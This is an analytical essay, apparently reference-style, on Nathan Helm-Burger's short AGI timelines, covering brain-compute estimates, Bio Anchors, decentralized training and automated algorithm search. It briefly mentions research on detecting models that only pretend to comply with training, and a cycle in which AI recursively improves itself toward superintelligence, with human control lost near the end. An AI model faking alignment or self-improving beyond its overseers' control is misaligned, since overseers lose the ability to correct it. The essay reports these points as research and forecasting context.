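# Nathan Helm-Burger's Arguments for Short AI Timelines

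## Who Nathan Helm-Burger is and what dates they gave

Nathan Helm-Burger is an AI safety researcher with a background in neuroscience and machine learning. They write on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers and amateurs debate topics including the future of AI. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. Helm-Burger's timelines are short. In December 2024 they wrote that they had been arguing for "2027-ish AGI" for several years. They added that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, would be possible before 2028.

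Helm-Burger bases the forecast mainly on the beliefs that the human brain does no more computing than present hardware can supply, and that AI systems will soon find much better ways to use that hardware. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Developers can improve a model by scaling, which means training it with more compute and data without changing the basic method. They can also improve it through algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that give the same capability for less compute or data, or more capability for the same amount. Helm-Burger puts most weight on algorithmic progress, and expects it to come from automated AI research, in which AI systems themselves propose, code, run and judge experiments.

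A date of 2027 was early by the standards of the field. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model, Bio Anchors, uses biological quantities such as the brain's computing power to estimate the compute needed for "transformative" AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). The model gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which covered 2,778 published researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 23 or 92 years away, depending on how the question was phrased. When Feng and colleagues polled 138 researchers at a 2024 workshop on AGI, 16.6% said AGI was five years away or less.

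Helm-Burger came to AI safety from general machine learning. In *All of Nathan Helm-Burger's Comments + Replies*, a running collection on the Alignment Forum (LessWrong's sister site for technical work), they mention a six-month grant from the Long Term Future Fund to make the move. In a later comment, they wonder whether their team's noise-injection technique could help detect models that only pretend to go along with their training. They have also developed evaluations of how much AI could help someone cause a biological catastrophe.

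Some of the evidence behind Helm-Burger's views is private. Confidentiality agreements cover part of the biological work. In the December 2024 statement, Helm-Burger also admitted to "refusing to give my full details" in public about why they expected AGI around 2027, though they had shared more in private conversations. Outsiders can therefore examine only part of the reasoning, though they can check the dates against events.

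### The 2023 bet on GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks hobbyists had wrapped it in programs such as AutoGPT, which run the model in a loop so it can pursue a goal over many steps. Some people hoped these programs would improve themselves, but the programs did not get far. Helm-Burger's *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?* (2023) answers those who took this failure as evidence against the prospects of self-improving AI in general.

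In that post, Helm-Burger made a forecast about GPT-5 without giving a year. They imagined the owners of a leading model spending millions of dollars on having the model read the research literature, turn it into code and test the results. They guessed that GPT-4 fell just short of what such a system needs, and they bet that GPT-5 would be good enough. They felt about 95% confident that it would work "for at least a few rounds of improvement", but wrote that it was "unclear" whether progress would then taper off or accelerate. A few rounds of improvement is far short of AGI, so the 95% doesn't directly measure their confidence in any AGI date.

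Helm-Burger had set a harder test on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions about the future. Their market, *Will GPT-5 be capable of recursive self-improvement?*, requires several steps of clear improvement, with later versions of the system demonstrably better than earlier ones at making further improvements. The system must do this with little engineering around it, and the effect must appear using less than 3% of the FLOP used to train GPT-5. Helm-Burger bet on yes. Another user complained at one point that Helm-Burger held 98% of the roughly 18,200 YES shares.

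Helm-Burger also wrote under the market that they were assuming GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. If scaling hit a ceiling and GPT-5 was a much smaller advance, they thought recursive self-improvement would be "much less likely".

At the end of 2023, Helm-Burger updated their estimate of the compute needed for self-improvement. They had expected the first signs at under 0.1% of GPT-5's training compute, and now added that a gain as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 50% to 100% of that compute. They called this a clarification, and it mostly is one, because the first figure is for early signs and the second is for a full generation of progress. They remained confident that clear evidence would appear at around 3%. The update did not address when a full generation of self-improvement would happen.

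### 2024: a best guess, a worst case and a date

Helm-Burger's first recorded forecast with a timeframe is from 2024, in a comment under a LessWrong post that surveyed published timelines. Their "best guess" was that a model about as capable as they expected GPT-5 or GPT-6 to be (or the equivalent Claude 4 or 5) would be enough to automate the search for algorithms. They did not expect the search to take more than a year. They therefore predicted a period of algorithmic discovery in the next "2 − 3 years", or by 2026 or 2027, along with a strong increase in capabilities even if compute and data stayed constant.

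This is the closest to a central estimate among the statements from that year, though Helm-Burger attached no probability to it. It concerns when breakthroughs would arrive, which they described as strengthening AGI capabilities. They did not give a date for AGI itself, and they felt "very uncertain" about how fast things would move afterwards. One reader accepted the general argument and disputed only the speed.

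Helm-Burger's *A path to human autonomy* (2024), an essay from that autumn, has a different purpose. It lays out a plan for getting humanity through the arrival of advanced AI and biotechnology, and the dates in it describe what the plan must survive. Helm-Burger picks what they see as a worst case with "above 1% likelihood", in which both technologies keep accelerating and no plateau comes. Within five years, so by late 2029, this scenario has:

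- AI that does nearly all computer tasks at an above-average human level and handles tasks with many steps;
- AI that can start a process of recursive self-improvement, along with algorithmic advances that make AI agents much cheaper to create;
- AI that can run most laboratory work in biology through robots, and clear evidence that some general AI systems can design weapons capable of destroying civilization.

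They gave a smaller chance, over the same five years, to some more dramatic events. Most experts might agree that an AI system is conscious. A discovery might let anyone build a self-improving agent on a home computer. The largest models might become substantially more intelligent than the average human, even in areas where they were then weak, such as spatial understanding. Helm-Burger thought all of these things would "very likely" happen within 15 years, or by about 2039, but hoped the more extreme ones would not happen for at least two or three years.

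Helm-Burger's "above 1%" for the five-year scenario is a minimum. They considered the scenario likely enough to plan for, and their actual estimate could be anything higher. The passage uses firm probability language only for the 15-year horizon. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that point readers to the essay, Helm-Burger thought it very likely that within ten years anyone with a personal computer would be able to create a digital being of human-level capability. That forecast is about how widely the technology will spread, so the first such system would presumably come a good deal earlier.

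On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and its results prompted comments that AGI now looked close. A LessWrong user responded by asking for the strongest arguments for very short timelines, complaining that many people who held them gave no reasons. Helm-Burger answered with the clearest date they have given, AGI around 2027. They expected "super-smart AGI" within a few months of full AGI. If they were right, they wrote, the period from 2026 to 2027 would contain as much progress on generally intelligent systems as all of history before it, so ASI would be possible before 2028. They thought only "social factors", such as a massively destructive war or an internationally enforced pause, would change these timelines.

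In that answer, "2027-ish" is an approximate point forecast. The claim about ASI is that it will be possible by a certain date, which could be true even if nobody builds it. The remark about social factors rules out any technical reason for delay, which is a very confident claim about a technology that does not exist yet.

Helm-Burger said they had held the view for several years, so they did not present the date as a reaction to o3. The 2023 post and the Manifold market neither confirm nor contradict that claim, because neither gives a year for AGI.

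In the discussion that followed, Helm-Burger put about 20% on scaling leading to AGI soon. If it did not, they thought the big labs would naturally turn from scaling to experimentation, and they gave experimentation about an 80% chance of working in under two years if the labs made it a major focus. If the labs do turn, the two figures combine to 84% (the 20%, plus 80% of the remaining 80%). This is not an 84% chance of AGI by 2027, because the labs might not turn, and the two years start only when they do.

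A bet in the same thread implies a much lower minimum probability. A skeptical commenter offered to stake 600 "reputation points" against 200 of Helm-Burger's that the description of 2026 to 2028 would not come true, and Helm-Burger happily accepted. Risking 200 to win 600 is favorable on average if the chance of winning is above 25%. Helm-Burger was probably more confident than that, but the bet does not show it. They also agreed that AI systems were then near zero at guiding and correcting themselves on long, open-ended tasks, but expected this to improve dramatically within 12 months.

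The December answer is hard to reconcile with the autumn essay. In the essay, Helm-Burger gave models substantially smarter than the average human by late 2029 a smaller chance than a scenario described as a worst case. A couple of months later, Helm-Burger thought something far beyond that was possible before 2028, with only social factors in the way. The intended audience may explain the difference, since Helm-Burger first wrote the essay for a contest, and a plan for surviving the worst case will persuade more people if they don't have to accept the author's own timelines. Helm-Burger also assumed in the essay that governments would act, and argued that nationalizing the leading labs could delay progress by "a couple of years, maybe even three", which is one of the social factors the December answer allows for. Neither explanation removes the tension entirely, and o3 had come out in between.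 The essay never gives a central estimate, so it can't show that Helm-Burger's central estimate moved.

Helm-Burger's description of the aftermath does seem to change over these two years. In 2023 they could not say whether self-improvement would fade or accelerate. In the 2024 comment they expected a strong increase in capabilities but were very uncertain about the pace. By December they expected superhuman systems within months of AGI. I would be cautious about comparing these statements, since they wrote each for a different discussion, but the change is clearer than any change in the date.

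### 2025: two to three years, and doubts about the question

In January 2025 Helm-Burger took part in another LessWrong exchange, this time about whether AI could greatly speed up AI research. They put their timelines at "2-3 years out", which means between early 2027 and early 2028. The 2024 comment had given the same interval, but for algorithmic breakthroughs rather than for their timelines as a whole. Both statements fit "2027-ish", and the simplest reading is that Helm-Burger's expected date had not changed.

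In the same exchange, Helm-Burger named a result that would change their mind. They had specific hypotheses about neglected approaches and were trying to turn them into experiments. If they got enough engineering help and compute to run those experiments, and the results looked like dead ends, their timelines would lengthen to 5–10 years and they would be much less confident of rapid gains after AGI. Much of the gap between 2027 and the early 2030s therefore depends on ideas that Helm-Burger has not published. Even the longer timeline would bring AGI by 2035, well before the Bio Anchors median of 2052.

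Helm-Burger was more cautious in January than in December. They thought the skills that o3 and its predecessor o1 were beginning to show might make coding agents reliable enough to set up much more of the work on new kinds of experiment, but added, "Can't be sure of success. Can't be sure of a wall."

In early 2025 Helm-Burger also questioned whether it was still worth asking for a single AGI date. When another commenter suggested that AI already met the looser definitions of AGI, and that people should forecast the particular effects they cared about, Helm-Burger largely agreed. AI seemed to them to be at "AGI for most stuff", with uneven skills and some dramatic failures. They thought it made more sense to ask what research would fix each remaining weakness and how long that would take. They didn't withdraw the 2027 forecast in saying this, but it makes the forecast harder to score, because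 someone who thinks AI is already most of the way to AGI may count its arrival differently from someone who is waiting for a system without those gaps.

GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, and many testers found it underwhelming. Peter Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* (2025) that the consensus among evaluators with good track records was that it was an incremental improvement. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise found no very large jumps that year, although progress had been somewhat faster than before. By the evaluation group METR's measure, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. Much of that acceleration may have been a one-time bump from o3.

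This is bad news for the 2023 bet, since Helm-Burger had assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. How bad depends on the comparison, because testers in August 2025 were judging GPT-5 against its most recent predecessors, including o3, rather than against GPT-4, which was by then more than two years old. Traders on Manifold hardly reacted, with the market at 14% in April 2025 and 16% in February 2026, when it was still open.

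GPT-5's reception counts less against the 2027 date. In their 2024 comment, Helm-Burger had already acknowledged that the search for algorithms might need a model as capable as GPT-6 was expected to be, and they based the forecast on what a model could do, not on its name. Their later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum discuss ethics, including shrimp welfare and the case against negative utilitarianism, and give no new date for AGI, so those comments don't indicate whether Helm-Burger still expects it in 2027.

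## How much computing power the brain needs

Helm-Burger's argument that present hardware is good enough for AGI starts from an estimate that the human brain does about 1e15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) FLOP per second (FLOP/s). If that is right, a handful of AI chips can match one brain in raw speed.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to modeling the brain's own mechanisms. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on about 0.1 to 1 spikes (brief electrical pulses) per second, for a total of 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second. Carlsmith found 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible,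 which allows 1 to 100 operations for each of these spikes.

Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. One was to take the computing power needed to imitate some of what the retina and the visual cortex do, which computers can already manage, and scale it up to the whole brain. Some models of the retina implied higher numbers, but Carlsmith considered them weak evidence. Another was to use the brain's energy consumption to limit how much computing it can do, since physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

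Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. A chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do 1e14 FLOP/s. But Carlsmith assumed the right software, "which may be very hard to create", along with enough memory and enough bandwidth to keep the chips busy. He wrote that even if his best guesses were right, they would not imply brain-level AI anytime soon.

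### How Bio Anchors gets from the brain to a date

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, also used about 1e15 FLOP/s as the central estimate for the brain. Cotra multiplied this by ten because the neural networks of 2020 seemed crude compared with the brain, and so assumed a transformative model would run on about 1e16 FLOP/s.

Training a model costs far more than running it. Cotra estimated the cost with this formula:

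$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the compute the model uses per second of experience. $P$ is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points needed to set them. $H$ is the "horizon length", the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether the model did well.

Rohin Shah worked through the central figures in a summary posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*. A model running on 1e16 FLOP/s would have about 3e14 parameters. With $\alpha$ at about 0.8, it would need about 1e13 data points, so training would take roughly 1e29 FLOP times the horizon length. Cotra's own distributions center on a figure ten times higher. The horizon length, which Cotra called the biggest source of uncertainty, could be one second for predicting the next word or decades for a task like scientific research.

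Cotra combined three versions of this calculation with three other biological comparisons. The weights below are Cotra's, and the medians come from a 2022 explainer by the research group Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Basis for the training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per data point | 1e32 | 20% |
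| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, minutes to days per data point | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, days to decades per data point | 1e37 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains did over evolutionary history | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough. To get a date, Cotra projected when some developer could afford the required compute. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. The model's resulting median was 2052.

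### Helm-Burger's two claims

In a 2024 comment, Helm-Burger wrote that Carlsmith and Cotra had overestimated the "AGI-relevant compute of the human brain" by 10 to 100 times. In another comment, they said they had spent a few months on the question, using different sources from Carlsmith's, and had also arrived at about 1e15 FLOP/s, perhaps slightly more but below 5e15. These claims are hard to reconcile, because 1e15 is the central figure in both reports Helm-Burger criticizes. If those estimates were 10 to 100 times too high, the correct figure would be 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s.

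Helm-Burger may have been comparing 1e15 with the 1e16 that Cotra assigned to a transformative model, which is 10 times larger, or with the 1e17 at the top of Carlsmith's range, which is 100 times larger. This fits their December 2024 answer, in which they criticized only Cotra and said that a careful reading of Carlsmith supported 1e15. But Cotra added the extra factor of ten to allow for the software of 2020, so disputing it means disagreeing about algorithms rather than about the brain.

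Alternatively, "AGI-relevant" could mean that AGI needs only part of what the brain does. Helm-Burger has said elsewhere that a specific skill such as math or language relies mostly on about 5% of the brain, and 5% of 1e15 is 5e13. But a general system needs many skills, and Helm-Burger does not make this argument in either comment about brain compute.

Helm-Burger said they had written a report on the overestimate, but there appears to be no public version, so outsiders can't tell which reading is correct. The comparison with Cotra's 1e16 seems more likely. Others argue for lower figures. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, for example, defends 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. When a commenter raised that number, Helm-Burger was curious about the reasons but kept to 1e15.

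They also pointed out that their estimate covers what the brain does over seconds. Slower processes, such as protein signaling and changes in gene expression, add little to the FLOP/s but make the brain's learning more complex than spike counts suggest. This counts against short timelines if it means the brain's way of learning will be hard to work out.

### What the correction is worth

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that compute for frontier training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If the 10-to-100-fold correction is right and applies directly to training, then with growth of four to five times a year, training runs would reach the required compute about a year and a half sooner for a 10-fold cut and about three years sooner for a 100-fold cut.

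Inside Bio Anchors the effect can be larger, because a model that runs on less compute also has fewer parameters and so needs less data. For the three brain-sized networks in the table, a 10-fold cut in the model's FLOP/s reduces training compute about 63-fold. That shifts the timeline two and a half to three years earlier, and a 100-fold cut shifts it five to six years earlier. The evolution anchor doesn't move, because it counts the computation done by tiny worm-like ancestors. Even the largest of these shifts would leave Cotra's median in the 2040s.

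Bio Anchors did turn out to be much too slow, but in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, the input Cotra had spent the least time on. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to forecast that effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

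Alexander says the model has about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to cross. That takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When the forecaster John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI. Alexander also found that dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changed the result.

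At the faster rate, a 10-fold cut in the training compute required brings the forecast date forward by slightly less than a year. Helm-Burger was right that Bio Anchors gave too late a date and right to stress algorithms, but the estimate of the brain's computing power explains little of the error.

### The connectome and training across data centers

Helm-Burger also argues from the connectome, the map of connections between the parts of the brain. *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* (Rosen and Halgren, 2022) combined brain scans with fiber counts from tissue to estimate how many axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output, run between areas of the human cortex. The median was about 6,200 for two areas in the same hemisphere and about 1,300 for areas in opposite hemispheres. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022) called the numbers "astoundingly small" in a commentary, *The highways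 and byways of the brain*.

A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. If each axon carries at most 200 bits a second, 6,200 axons carry at most about 1.2 million bits a second, or a fiftieth of what a typical home internet connection can upload. This rough figure shows why the finding interested Helm-Burger. If distant parts of the brain can work together over links that carry so little data, perhaps distant data centers can train one AI system over the internet.

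In the December 2024 answer, Helm-Burger imagined running 10,000 brain equivalents in parallel to keep the training time reasonable. Helm-Burger thought existing bandwidth between data centers would be more than enough. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, the brain equivalents would need 1e19 FLOP/s in total. If the work divides perfectly, together they would get through 20 years of experience in about 17.5 hours.

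The connectome offers little support for this example. It suggests that a single model can be split into regions that exchange little data while it runs, but 10,000 copies learning in parallel must keep merging what each has learned, which no brain does. With standard methods, merging means sending an update for every parameter. For a model with 1e14 parameters at 32 bits each, sending one update over a 5-gigabit line would take about a week, much longer than the whole 17.5-hour run. A terabit line would take less than an hour, and compression would help, so the scheme may still be feasible. It is also unclear whether 10,000 copies with 17.5 hours of experience each can learn what one person learns in 20 years, since later lessons build on earlier ones.

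The brain evidence is more complicated than the median suggests. Rosen and Halgren conclude that detailed information travels either through dense local connections or through a few exceptionally strong long-range ones. Another commenter similarly asked Helm-Burger whether information might cross the brain in short hops between neighboring areas.

Engineers have meanwhile made decentralized training work by other means. With the DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing an update, which cuts the bandwidth needed about 500-fold with a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates by simple extrapolation that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single site to get the same result. That would increase Helm-Burger's 17.5 hours to a little over four days.

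In June 2025, Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025) covered a distributed training run with more than 100 billion parameters, up from a previous frontier of roughly 10 to 30 billion. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a later version of the method that tolerates failures at individual sites. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronized training and matched the quality of training at a single site.

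These results support Helm-Burger's view that decentralized training is possible, though they cover only four regions and his example uses 10,000 copies of a brain. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, and Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. This gap affects who can build AGI more than when it arrives, because a single frontier data center could already supply about 3e20 FLOP/s, 30 times what Helm-Burger's example requires.

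### Whether enough hardware gives a date

The same data center has the raw speed of 300,000 brains if each runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, or of 3,000 if each runs at the top of Carlsmith's range. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s does about 1e24 FLOP in 32 years, and the largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 100 times that or more. Helm-Burger's claim that the hardware is sufficient is therefore fairly safe, even if their figure for the brain is much too low. But those runs did not produce AGI, so something besides the amount of compute was missing.

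The main objection to predicting the date of AGI from hardware is that the date also depends on algorithms. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that the date depends on how much compute is available, how fast knowledge of algorithms grows, and how much compute AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. His example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain at 1e13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

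Yudkowsky does not dispute that the hardware could be sufficient. He is confident that someone with enough understanding could build a human-level mind using less compute than the brain. He objects that nobody knows when that understanding will come, and that a lower estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't help predict it.

Helm-Burger replies that the right algorithms "are available to be found, and are hinted at by existing neuroscience data". They have suggested, for example, that a small neural network of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 parameters could stand in for each column of cortex (a group of around 100 neurons that work together) and keep 80–90% of its effective capacity. They say the tricky part is finding the rules for connecting the columns. In a talk called *Bottlenecks in the brain*, Helm-Burger proposed that the narrow links in the connectome point to a new architecture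 for AI models. That gives researchers somewhere to look, but it is unclear from the talk's summary whether the new architecture would be competitive with existing models.

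## Whether AI systems can find much better algorithms

Helm-Burger expects AI systems to do most of the work of finding the missing algorithms. In a LessWrong comment they described the process as a cycle:

1. Developers scale up existing models until AI agents are just good enough to be useful in AI research.
2. A large project runs many of these agents in parallel, and they find better algorithms and architectures (the overall designs of neural networks).
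3. Developers train models with the new architectures at large scale, and these models are much more competent researchers.
4. The process repeats over a few months or years until it produces AGI.
5. The AGI improves itself in the same way, if people instruct or allow it to, until it becomes ASI.

The forecast relies on scaling only for the first step, so it doesn't require bigger versions of present models to become AGI directly. Helm-Burger does not think the process is inevitable. They think people can and should intervene at many points, and would lose control only near the end.

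Helm-Burger estimated in *A path to human autonomy*, an autumn 2024 essay, that coding assistants were speeding up AI research by 5–20%. They thought a jump to more than 100%, perhaps with the next generation of models, could start explosive progress.

### How fast the search would have to go

Helm-Burger imagines a skeptic who points out that seven years of work on the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, brought only about a 1,000-fold improvement, and who concludes that a million-fold improvement in the next five years is unlikely. Helm-Burger replies that past rates are a good guide only while research effort stays similar. If AI greatly increases the amount of research, a million-fold gain in the time a 1,000-fold gain used to take becomes much more plausible. Helm-Burger calls this a "worst likely case", meaning one that society should prepare for.

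A 1,000-fold gain in seven years is about 2.7-fold a year, and a million-fold gain in seven years is about 7.2-fold a year:

$$1{,}000^{1/7} \approx 2.7 \qquad 1{,}000{,}000^{1/7} \approx 7.2$$

A million is 1,000 squared, so the pace only doubles when measured in orders of magnitude, which is much less extreme than "a million-fold" sounds. The skeptic's five-year version needs almost 16-fold a year, or 2.8 times the old pace on the same measure. At the doubled pace, the million-fold gain would arrive in 2031, seven years after the essay. The gain by late 2027 would be about 370-fold, compared with 19-fold at the old pace, and nobody knows whether that is enough for AGI.

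As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, algorithmic progress has been fairly steady even though the number of researchers has multiplied. This suggests that each improvement takes more work than the last. If a round of the cycle makes research twice as fast but the next improvement takes three times as much work, that improvement takes 50% longer to arrive and the cycle slows down. For Helm-Burger's forecast to hold, AI must add research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

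### What the learning gap shows

A commenter who agreed with Helm-Burger was asked why anyone should expect easy algorithmic gains, and pointed to sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill. The commenter wrote that people take in about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while growing up, and that the leading language models get orders of magnitude more. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 10,000 times as much data as a person. The commenter added that closing this gap was not guaranteed to be easy.

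In the essay, Helm-Burger similarly takes how fast animals learn as a reason to believe that deep learning is far from the best possible algorithm. They think current models are much more powerful than a mouse brain, yet mice learn some things better.

The gap is good evidence that better learning methods exist, but weaker evidence about timelines. Another commenter objected that a method needing little data might use a lot of compute for each token. In that case, developers could get an equally good AI researcher by spending the same compute on present methods, and discovering the new method would not bring AGI closer. Data was not yet the main limit on scaling, so using less of it was not urgent.

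The largest training runs of 2025 used 10,000 times as much data as a brain takes in during its first 32 years and, by Helm-Burger's estimate of the brain's computing power, roughly 100 times as much compute. Those runs fell short of AGI, so brain-like learning might reduce the compute needed to reach it by a factor of more than 100. However, the comparison leaves out everything that evolution built into the brain before birth, and it doesn't support a factor like a million.

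### How large past gains were

Helm-Burger has also defended the essay's 1,000-fold figure for the transformer, listing improvements to data selection, training procedures, the use of hardware and other parts of the process. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who follows training compute closely, put the gain at only 5- to 20-fold, measured by how much less compute a model needs to predict text equally well.

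Nesov's main evidence was Llama 3 405B, an open model that Meta trained with about 4e25 FLOP using conservative, published methods. Nesov argued that if methods had improved 1,000-fold since the original transformer, somebody should have been able to match this model for about $300,000, and nobody had come close. Llama was also nearly as capable as the best closed models, so the leading labs could not have had very effective secret methods. Helm-Burger agreed that the labs' secrets seemed to give them at most a twofold advantage, and wrote, "Perhaps I am wrong that these improvements add up to 1000x".

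If Nesov is right, the old pace was only 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year. A million-fold gain in seven years would then require research to go about five to nine times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

Other estimates are closer to Helm-Burger's. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that almost all the evidence indicates the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Even a threefold yearly reduction compounds to about 2,200-fold over seven years. But these estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and most of the improvement may have come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

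MIT FutureTech, a lab that studies trends in computing, found a reason the estimates disagree so much. Its paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with a "retro" one that lacks the changes made since 2017, and with an LSTM, an older type of network. The researchers ran the comparisons at increasing scale to see whether each innovation's advantage stayed constant or grew.

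Most of the innovations the researchers tested saved the same proportion of compute at every scale, and together these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. When the researchers extrapolated to a training run of 2e23 FLOP, 91% of the total gain came from two changes that save more as runs get larger: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the Chinchilla correction took years partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge.

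This mostly favors Nesov. Helm-Burger counts only gains made after the transformer's invention, which excludes the switch from LSTMs, and Nesov does not count Chinchilla as an algorithmic improvement. That leaves the group of changes worth less than tenfold. But the study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the methods that taught models such as o1 to reason at length. Nesov acknowledged that nobody knew how much compute those methods save. Helm-Burger also cares less about efficiency than about how capable a model can get at all. They argued that if a model kept getting smarter at a decent rate with more training, then training GPT-4 for ten times as long would probably have produced AGI already.

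### The innovation overhang

Helm-Burger thinks many of the ideas that AI researchers need have already been published in computer science and neuroscience, but nobody has tested them at modern scale. Helm-Burger calls these ideas the "innovation overhang". AI agents could combine ideas from different papers, or try forgotten ones on modern hardware. Helm-Burger expects this to produce many new concepts even if most attempts fail. They proposed a benchmark in which an AI system takes two papers, forms a hypothesis that combines their assumptions, writes and runs the tests, and reports the results.

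They were responding to Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AGI. Another forecaster had argued for short timelines from AI's progress on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Byrnes objected that these tasks are much more straightforward than inventing a new paradigm. If AGI needs new paradigms, and AI can't invent them until somebody finds one that lets it, then automating the easier work might not help much. Byrnes presented this as a possibility rather than a prediction.

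Byrnes's example was belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network of related facts, which Judea Pearl devised in 1982. A 1960s mainframe could have run it, so slow computers had not delayed its discovery. Byrnes doubted that automated engineers would have found it sooner. Radford Neal replied that Robert Gallager had published the method in 1962 as a way to correct errors in transmitted data. Neal had noticed in 1996 that the two methods were the same.

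This is a good example of an innovation overhang. The idea was in print for 20 years before Pearl found it independently, and an AI system that had read both fields might have made the connection much earlier. But another commenter added that Gallager hadn't seen how widely the method applied, and that Pearl at first limited it to problems it could solve exactly. The breakthrough was an approximate method for all kinds of problems, and finding the earlier work wouldn't have been enough to produce it. We also can't tell from one case, picked with hindsight, how often such searches succeed.

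The cost of each test matters as much as the success rate. If one idea in 1,000 works and each test costs $10,000, each success costs $10 million, which a large lab can easily afford. At $1 million per test, each success costs $1 billion. MIT FutureTech's result makes Helm-Burger's overhang more plausible, because an idea that once failed on a small network might work well on a large one, but it also means a cheap test can miss the best ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and reports that some advances that depend on compute bring little benefit, or even do harm, at small scale.

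Researchers can reduce this problem by testing an idea at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows as the size increases. Helm-Burger argues that they can already predict fairly well how strong an algorithm will become by training small versions of it on carefully selected data.

### The exchange with Thane Ruthenis

In the January 2025 exchange about speeding up AI research, Helm-Burger discussed these limits with Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer who was skeptical of a dramatic acceleration. They were commenting on *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, a post that describes a slow and a fast path to AGI. In its slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed at which people find the conceptual breakthroughs they need. The post explains this by Amdahl's law, under which the work that AI can't help with limits the overall speed-up:

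$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the work that AI speeds up and $s$ is how many times faster AI makes that work. If AI can do half the work instantly and can't help with the rest, research goes twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to help with at least 90% of the work.

Ruthenis thought compute and research taste, the judgment to pick ideas worth pursuing, limit progress much more than engineering does. Labs already use all their compute, and running AI researchers would take some of it away from experiments. If labs were short of engineers, they could hire more. Results from small experiments often don't carry over to large models, and fitting a new technique into an existing system takes a senior researcher who understands the whole system. Ruthenis concluded that AI short of AGI might double the speed of research but would not increase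 it tenfold.

One commenter objected that newer algorithms beat older ones even at small scale. Ruthenis answered that the difference was probably much larger at large scale, which made the best ideas easier to recognize there. MIT FutureTech found roughly this pattern ten months later.

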